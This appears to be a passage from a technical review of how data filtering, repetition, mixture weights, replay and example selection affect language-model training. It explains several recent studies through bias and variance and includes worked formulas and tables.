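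A developer can also make the cut-off less strict by repeating good documents more often than mediocre ones. Fang and colleagues tried this when they had about 280 billion tokens, many of them duplicates, and needed 138 billion. Using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others scored 41.2, compared with 40.4 for five copies of only the very best. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the formulas for averages, in which giving less relevant records a low weight is better than discarding them.

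### What a quality classifier selects

Many strict filters use a classifier trained to distinguish a small set of good reference documents from ordinary web pages. Developers keep the web pages that the classifier rates as most similar to the reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) shows that this filtering does not always bring the training data closer to the reference set, and that developers might not want to train on the reference set itself even if it were large enough.

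A well-trained classifier ranks documents by how common they are in the reference set divided by how common they are on the web. This ratio is the same as the importance weight, but the filter only keeps documents whose ratio is above a cut-off. Suppose the reference set is 60% ordinary articles and 40% textbook pages, and the web is 50% junk, 45% ordinary articles and 5% textbook pages. The ratio is 0 for junk, 1.3 for articles and 8 for textbook pages. If we keep the highest-ranked half of the web, we lose only the junk. If we keep the top 5%, only textbook pages remain, although most of the reference set is articles.

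The experiments showed this pattern in models with 350 million parameters, trained on web text filtered with several reference sets. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on a benchmark of school science questions generally rose. But for most reference sets, the loss on the reference documents fell and then rose, and with the strictest filters it was sometimes higher than with no filter. When the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score, stricter filtering steadily reduced the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply increased it on the lowest-scoring part.

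They also compared the classifier with importance sampling, which selects web documents so that the mix matches the reference set. Importance sampling gave a lower loss on the reference documents. It also gave higher benchmark accuracy when the reference set was the benchmark's own questions, but lower accuracy when it was a general collection of instructions and answers. The general collection was therefore only a rough guide to the real target, and matching it more closely did not help.

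In another test, Nait Saada and colleagues used the top 20% of the web, as ranked by one classifier, as a new reference set. A model trained on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then trained a second classifier to recognise documents from the set and kept the top 1% of the web by its score. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. Neither model had to repeat any data, so the stricter selection must have been better for this purpose. The researchers still advise developers to use filters mainly for removing bad text, because very small selections lack variety.

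### Why small tests can pick the wrong filter

Developers usually compare filters by training small models, which is risky if the best filter depends on scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of Common Crawl. For each version, they described the loss as the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the data grow.

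Filtering changed every part of this formula, often in opposite directions. One version of the data was filtered only by how predictable its text was, while another was also filtered to remove offensive content, garbled text and unpopular websites. According to the fitted curves for data size, the more filtered version gives a lower loss up to roughly 2 trillion tokens, and the less filtered version gives a lower loss beyond that. This crossover is an extrapolation, since no run used more than 200 billion tokens.

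The ranking also depended on whether model size, data or compute was the limiting factor. Removing duplicates was more consistently useful than the other filters. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text but, according to the fitted curves, reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss about 100-fold. Training on a copy takes as much compute as training on a new document but adds little information, so removing copies loses almost no information.

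### How far bias and variance explain the results

None of these studies measured bias and variance separately. They report loss or accuracy, so explaining their results in terms of bias and variance is an interpretation. Researchers could test this interpretation with the method Yang and colleagues used for image classifiers.

Repetition seems to do harm by increasing variance. A strict filter leaves few documents, and a model trained on them ten times fits their peculiarities. Weight decay is a standard way to reduce variance, and it helped most when the data were repeated most. Fang and colleagues also found that a larger model tolerates fewer repeats for the same total number of tokens, as we would expect if greater capacity increases variance.

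Variance is a less convincing explanation for the Apple results. The models trained on 3% and 30% of the pool were trained on the same number of tokens, with no repeats. The looser selection was more varied, which may have reduced variance a little, but its main advantage for large models was probably that the less relevant documents harmed them less than small models. The bias from auxiliary data may shrink as model capacity grows.

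Mohri and colleagues give a simple model of how this could happen. A linear predictor has to pass its inputs through r intermediate numbers. The data come from k sources, each with its own rule connecting inputs to outputs, and inputs from different sources have nothing in common. Each rule requires one intermediate number, so the best predictor learns all the rules if r is at least k, and only some of them otherwise. In the simplest case, it learns those with the highest product of frequency and strength.

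Suppose 20% of the data are useful, 80% are junk, and the two rules are equally strong. With r = 1, the best predictor learns the junk rule and not the useful one, so removing the junk helps a lot. With r = 2, it learns both, and filtering doesn't help. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so all the error is bias. Capacity had the same effect when we fitted a line and a quadratic to data from the wrong range.

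Real text is messier, but a language model can often identify the type of document from its text. About 72% of the unfiltered sample failed the English filter, and a few words are enough to recognise Spanish or Chinese. A large model can learn to continue Spanish text in Spanish without changing how it continues English text, so the language serves the same purpose as the hospital's name in pooled records.

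The shuffled documents allow a more direct check. At the start of a document, the model has no earlier words to indicate whether the text is shuffled, so its prediction for the first token has to be a compromise between normal openings and random words. Mohri and colleagues found that adding twice as much shuffled text as normal text improved the average loss over whole documents, but not the loss on the first token. They do not expect larger models to overcome this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

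Some of the benefit of clean data may come from faster learning. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on mixtures of normal and shuffled documents. In most cases, training on a mixture with fewer shuffled documents gave a lower loss, even when the test mixture contained more of them. With perfect training and plentiful data, the best training mixture would match the test mixture. The advantage of cleaner data shrank with longer training, so part of the case for strict filters may apply only when compute is limited.

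Capacity also cannot correct false statements that look just like true ones. If many ordinary-looking pages named Copenhagen as the capital of France, a large model would learn the mistake. Mohri and colleagues analyse this case with a predictor that gives each answer a probability equal to its share among similar training examples. Let p be the share with the correct answer, and let r now be the fraction of wrong examples that a filter keeps divided by the fraction of correct ones it keeps. The filter then reduces the loss on that question by:

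−ln(p + (1 − p)r)

The filter helps if r is below 1. For p = 0.5, removing every wrong example reduces the loss by 0.69. For p = 0.92, it reduces the loss by only 0.08, and a filter with r = 2 increases the loss by about the same amount. A strict filter can have a high r by accident if it discards nearly all documents about an obscure subject.

To estimate p, the researchers searched Common Crawl for documents related to benchmark questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, which gives a p of about 0.92. For world religions, they found no documents that contradicted the correct answer. They chose subjects with rare keywords to make the search practical, so the figures may not apply to topics such as diets or vaccines, where false claims could be much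 more common.

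## Combining scarce target data with plentiful general data

Developers who filter the web have more text than they can use, but those who want a model for a minor language or a specialist field can't get enough of the data they want. They usually mix what they have with general web text, which is plentiful but less relevant. They then have to choose how much of the training to devote to the target data, how often to repeat it, and at what stage to use it.

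### Mixture weight and repetition

The mixture weight h is the share of training tokens that come from the target data. The repetition r is the average number of times that training uses each target token:

r = h × total training tokens / unique target tokens

Suppose a developer has 50 million tokens of German and trains a model on 10 billion tokens in total. With h = 10%, the model processes a billion German tokens, so it trains on each document 20 times. With h = 1%, it trains on each one twice.

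Raising h should reduce bias, but it also repeats the same German text more often, which increases variance.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues measured this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Their target data included German, French and Swahili text, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia and scientific papers, and their general data were English web text. In the German experiments, they limited the target data to between 50 million and a billion tokens, tried many values of h, and measured the loss on held-out German text.

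When h was high and the German set was small, the loss fell and then rose as the model overfitted. The rise began at about the same r whether that r came from a high h or a small set. The best r grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Muennighoff and colleagues had found in 2023 that about four passes through a dataset are nearly as good as new data, and many developers treated four as a limit. But Muennighoff and colleagues repeated all of the training data, whereas a mixture continues to include new general text, which seems to slow memorisation of the target documents.

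A similar number of repetitions r can require very different weights. With 50 million German tokens, the best weight on the German data was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both weights correspond to roughly 20 repetitions of the German data. Larger models started to overfit sooner but still reached a lower loss than smaller ones.

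Sedova and colleagues also trained models without the limit, with 60 billion tokens of German available. The loss on German text then fell with every increase in h. General text had helped only because German was scarce, just as auxiliary records help a hospital with few patients much more than one with many.

### How repeated text loses value

To predict the best weight without a full set of training runs, Sedova and colleagues estimate how much each part of the mixture contributes. Let D be the number of unique target tokens and T the total number of training tokens. After r repetitions, the target data count as:

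D_T = D × (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

The effective data and the predicted loss are then:

D_eff = (1 − h)T + τD_T

loss = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

- The first pass through the target data counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. The constant r₁ sets how fast the value declines. However often the developer repeats the target data, they never count for more than 1 + r₁ times their size.
- (1 − h)T is the number of general tokens. Each of them counts in full because none repeats.
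- τ is the number of general tokens that one new target token is worth.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited effective data, while A and α describe how the loss falls as effective data grow.
- γh adjusts the loss in proportion to the target share. The researchers describe it as a cost of giving the target data more weight.

The table applies the formula to 50 million German tokens and 10 billion training tokens, with invented values of r₁ = 10 and τ = 5.

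| German share h | Repetitions r | Contribution of general text (billion tokens) | Contribution of German (billion tokens) | Effective data (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 9.95 | 0.25 | 10.2 |
| 2% | 4 | 9.80 | 0.90 | 10.7 |
| 8.5% | 17 | 9.15 | 2.25 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 100 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 7.8 |

If we replace one general token with one more German token, we lose 1 unit of effective data and gain τe^(−(r − 1)/r₁). Effective data therefore peaks at r = 1 + r₁ ln τ, which is about 17 here. Beyond that point, another reading of the German text adds less effective data than the same amount of new English text. The γh term shifts the best weight somewhat.

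Sedova and colleagues fitted the formula to the first half of each training run and used it to predict the second half. It explained 95% of the weighted variation in loss for German and 71% for sets of high-quality web text. A developer who used the formula to set h would waste a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with using the best weight. Using a formula that treated repeated text as new would waste 88%. Predictions for larger models were less reliable. When the researchers fitted the formula to small models and applied it to the 539-million-parameter one, the German share it predicted to be best wasted 58%.

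The formula also can't reproduce the overfitting that the researchers observed. For any fixed h, effective data keep growing as training continues, so the predicted loss always falls. The formula can still estimate which h is best for a given budget.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by separately modelling the loss on the target documents used in training, which falls as training continues, and the gap between that loss and the loss on new target documents, which grows. The sum of the two is the loss on new target documents, which can fall and then rise. After fitting these curves to mixtures with up to 5% symbolic music notation, the researchers correctly predicted that a 10% mixture would start to overfit after about 70 billion tokens.

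### A larger target set or a more relevant one

Developers can often enlarge the target set by defining it less strictly. To test this, Sedova and colleagues used a quality classifier to divide web pages into bands. They trained models with about 100 million parameters on each band mixed with unfiltered web text, then measured the loss on the classifier's reference documents.

The top 1% of pages contained only 26 million tokens. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture using this band had a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the best mixture using pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which were less relevant but more numerous. The result depended on how much text each band contained.

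| Text in each band | Band with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Original amounts | 95th–99th percentiles up to about 5 billion training tokens, then 90th–99th |
| Five times as much | 95th–99th percentiles up to about 14 billion training tokens, then 90th–99th |
| Ten times as much | 95th–99th percentiles throughout |
| About 135 million tokens in every band | Top 1% throughout |

When all the bands were the same size, the most relevant text gave the best results. The top 1% did badly in the main test because there was so little of it.

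The gap between 2.80 and 2.33 probably overstates the advantage of the broader band, because the researchers tried no weight below 10%. Over 30 billion tokens, a 10% weight repeats the top 1% of pages about 115 times. A weight of 1.3% to 1.7% would have repeated them only 15 to 20 times, and the model might then have overfitted much less.

### Why small experiments pick the wrong mixture

Developers usually choose the weight by running short pilot experiments. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki et al., 2026) shows why this can fail badly when one source is scarce.

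Researchers mixed web text with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing 117 million tokens. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which repeats the set about five times. They then ran a pilot with a sixteenth of the training tokens. In such a short run, even training only on WikiText would repeat it just twice, so repetition did little harm. The pilot's best mixture was therefore 100% WikiText, 85 percentage points more than was best for the full run.

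The remedy is to shrink the scarce data as well. If the pilot uses a fraction 1/S of the training tokens and the same fraction of WikiText, then:

repetitions in the pilot = h × (T/S) / (D/S) = hT/D

This matches the full run. With a sixteenth of WikiText, the pilot came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. For biomedical abstracts, the same change reduced the error from 70 points to 15.

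Matching repetition mainly saves compute. Without it, Zhou and colleagues could run pilots of two lengths and extrapolate to the full run, which gave an error of 9 points for WikiText. But for each mixture tested, the two pilots used 19% of the tokens in a full run, while the single matched pilot used 6%.

The remedy also failed for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. This model did best with about 24 repetitions of WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of the articles left too little distinct text for it to learn from. Matching raised the error from 25 points to 55.

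Matched pilots can also lead to using too much general data. In experiments that mixed web text with both WikiText and biomedical abstracts, selecting the mix with a single matched pilot gave 75% web text for a model with 124 million parameters and 85% for one with 757 million. The best shares in the full run were 45% and 65%.

The formula for the weighted average predicts an error in this direction. Cutting both sources to a sixteenth of their size multiplies their variances by 16 but leaves the shift unchanged, so the best weight on the auxiliary data rises. Pilots of several sizes can reveal this trend. For the larger model, a line fitted to two matched pilots gave the correct 65%.

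All of these experiments compared mixtures only by their loss on the scarce target data. A developer who also cares about general text would need to measure loss on it too, and would probably give the target data a lower weight.

### General data first, target data last

So far the mixture has stayed the same throughout training. Developers can instead pretrain a model on general data and then train it on target data, which is called fine-tuning. Some developers add a stage in between, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as midtraining. This stage typically mixes general text with more specialised text, such as code or mathematics.

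This order can reduce bias while keeping some of the variance reduction. Suppose the hospital starts from the average of the 1,000 outside records and repeatedly moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the average of its own 100 records, as gradient descent on the squared error does. After t steps, the outside average has a weight of 0.9^t in the estimate.

With the earlier shift of 0.15, the expected squared error starts at 0.0235 because the estimate is precise but biased. After 11 steps, the outside average has a weight of 0.31, close to the ideal 0.30, and the error is 0.0070. If the hospital continues for 50 steps, the outside average has almost no weight and the error rises to 0.0100. Stopping early is therefore another way to choose the weight.

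When a model has many parameters, some of the general data's influence can remain no matter how long fine-tuning lasts. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent on the target data never changes combinations of coefficients that don't affect predictions for the target examples, so those combinations keep the values learned from the general data.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, tested whether the last stage of training should contain only target data. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million were target data that the models could see several times. Replay, which mixes some general text back into the last stage, lowered the loss on new target text even though it made that stage's data less relevant.

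The table shows how many times as much target data a model would have needed to match each result without the change. In the first column, fine-tuning starts a new schedule of learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. In the other two, a single schedule covers both stages.

| Target data | Replay in separate fine-tuning | Replay with a single schedule | Replay and some target data in the first stage, with a single schedule |
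|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Computer code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Replay helped most when the first stage contained no target data. When the first stage already contained three-quarters of the target data, replay no longer helped with code. The schedule mattered even more than the mixture. Before any replay was added, switching to a single schedule helped as much as having 2.8 to 9.9 times as much target data.

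Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned existing models with 8 billion parameters. Replay improved accuracy by up to 2% on questions in Basque and by up to 4.5% on navigating websites. They suggest that replay helps because it slightly reduces a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning, and because it reduces variance by making the model less likely to overfit a few noisy target examples.

### Using target data from the beginning

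Baek and colleagues argue that developers should mix target data into pretraining rather than save it all for fine-tuning. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% was music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs, and then fine-tuned each model on the same specialist data. Each specialist dataset had 300 million tokens, so pretraining with a 5% share repeated it 33 times.

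Mixing the specialist data into pretraining lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry, compared with using it only in fine-tuning. For music, a model trained on the mixture reached the same loss with 1.75 times fewer pretraining tokens. For proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture did better than a 3-billion-parameter model that had seen proofs only in fine-tuning. Models trained on the mixture also overfitted less during fine-tuning, even though they had already seen the same documents many times. Replaying general data during ordinary fine-tuning helped, but less than early mixing.

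Mixing from the beginning helped less, and sometimes did harm, when the target set was only 3 to 30 million tokens of music and pretraining used at least 120 billion tokens. For the 30-million-token set, it worked better to add music only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share.

Baek and colleagues blame excessive repetition, but this can't be the whole explanation. The late mixture contains 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes, and so does the 0.1% share they also tried throughout training.

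*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also gave the mixed models more total passes through the specialist data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept that total fixed. Moving some of the music data from the last stage into pretraining slightly raised the loss on music at first, but after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with earlier exposure retained more about music. Some of the gain from early mixing therefore seems to come from the extra repetition that general text makes possible. Early exposure is most useful if the developer plans to train the model on something else later.

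Starting with unrelated data can also make a model worse on the target data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to a billion parameters spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish and the second half mostly on English. They finished with substantially higher loss on English than models trained on English from the start. But they had also seen only about half as much English, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the order of the data.

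### General data as a regulariser

*Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats general data as a regulariser, which is anything that limits how closely a model can fit its training data, such as weight decay. The paper applies this idea to post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions or do particular tasks.

At each training step, the method takes a batch of general examples and a batch of target examples. For each example, it calculates the gradient, which gives the change in the model's parameters that would reduce the loss fastest. The average gradient of the target batch indicates how the parameters should change, but it is noisy because the batch is small. The method therefore uses it only to select the general examples whose gradients are most similar to it, and updates the model with the average of those gradients.

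Hu and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods. Let g be the gradient that unlimited target data would give. The expected squared distance between the update and g is:

- V*/m when the update uses only m target examples, where V* is the variance of their gradients.
- b² + V/n when it uses n general examples without selection, where b is the distance between the average general gradient and g, and V is the variance of the general gradients.

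These errors have the same form as those of the target and auxiliary averages, but for gradients instead of lengths of stay. Suppose both variances are 8 and b² is 2. Eight general examples give an error of 3. One target example gives an error of 8 and four give an error of 2, so the better choice depends on how many target examples are available.

Selecting general examples is a compromise between the two. A method with more freedom to select can match the target gradient more closely, but it also fits more of the gradient's noise. Earlier methods select one set of examples for the whole model, so a single layer with very large gradients could determine the selection for all the others. Hu and colleagues select examples separately for each layer, because different examples turned out to suit different layers.

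A language model with a billion parameters was fine-tuned on four tasks, with 16 target examples for each. The scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with reference answers.

| Training method | Summarising conversations | Answering from a passage | Open questions | Questions with the passage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data, no selection | 22.4 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 9.0 |
| One selection for the whole model | 22.7 | 13.7 | 13.5 | 9.1 |
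| A separate selection for each layer | 29.3 | 48.3 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Target data only | 32.8 | 51.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

Selecting by layer beat the other two methods that used general data, and the gains were largest where the general data matched the task worst. But training on the 16 target examples alone did best at summarising, and did at least as well as the other methods at answering from a passage. The input in both tasks contains the information needed, so a few examples are enough to teach the style of the answer. The general data helped on the other two tasks, where the model has to know facts that 16 examples can't supply.

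The advantage was smaller and less consistent with a larger model and better-matched data. On competition mathematics, selecting by layer raised accuracy from 57.1% to 60.6% when the general data were a broad mixture of instructions. When the general data already consisted of reasoning problems, it lowered accuracy from 63.6% to 62.8%, although a more carefully prepared target set raised accuracy to 65.1%.

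Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own answers. When they trained a model to write less toxic text, selecting examples by their effect on the expected score reduced final toxicity to about a tenth of the level after standard training.

Their bias and variance describe the error of a single update, unlike the usual decomposition, which compares finished predictors trained on different samples. They also count V/n as bias because it would remain even if the target gradient were known exactly, though in an ordinary average it would be variance.

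The proofs also assume new random target examples at every step, while the experiments reuse sets of 16 or 32. If a set is unrepresentative, it biases every step in the same direction, so the errors don't average out. The theory therefore doesn't cover an important source of overfitting when target data are scarce.

### Small and large fine-tuning sets

Examples within a fine-tuning set also vary in relevance, so training on only some of them may work better. *The Harder The Better* (2025) selects examples by quality and difficulty, and reports that models trained on the chosen 5% outperformed models trained on the full set. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), accuracy on factual questions peaked at 240 fine-tuning examples and often declined significantly as more were added, up to 1,920.

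Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects*, offer a possible explanation for why adding easy or unrelated examples sometimes does harm. They study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that must estimate the coefficients of a linear regression from examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning changes its behaviour only for the kinds of input that the fine-tuning examples cover. The best examples therefore cover what pretraining missed, which is also where the pretrained model performs poorly. Other examples can overwrite a solution that was already good. Real language models are far more complicated, so the explanation may not fully apply to them.

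Selecting fewer examples doesn't always help. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) compares versions of a dataset about Indian knowledge systems, using language models as judges. A version with 13,882 question-answer pairs scored 6.39, while a cleaner version with 7,130 pairs scored 6.12. Expanding the first version to 20,000 pairs, mostly with automatically generated examples that contained many errors, gave 6.33. These differences are small compared with the noise in the judges' scores, so they don't clearly support either more cleaning or more data.

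*SFT-TA* (2025) comes closest to showing the effect of variance directly. It fine-tunes models to identify themes in text, using 100 to 900 examples. Most of the improvement came by 300 examples, and adding more mainly made the results more consistent across runs.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on long written solutions to reasoning problems and found that, for the same number of training steps, many passes through a small set gave substantially better results than fewer passes through a larger one. This is the hardest result to explain, because a small set that is no more relevant than the large one should give higher variance and no less bias. The advantage held across several models, benchmarks and data sources, but the researchers don't know why memorising the examples helps. It may be partly because a model needs to see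 each solution several times to learn from it, in which case a larger set would catch up with enough training.
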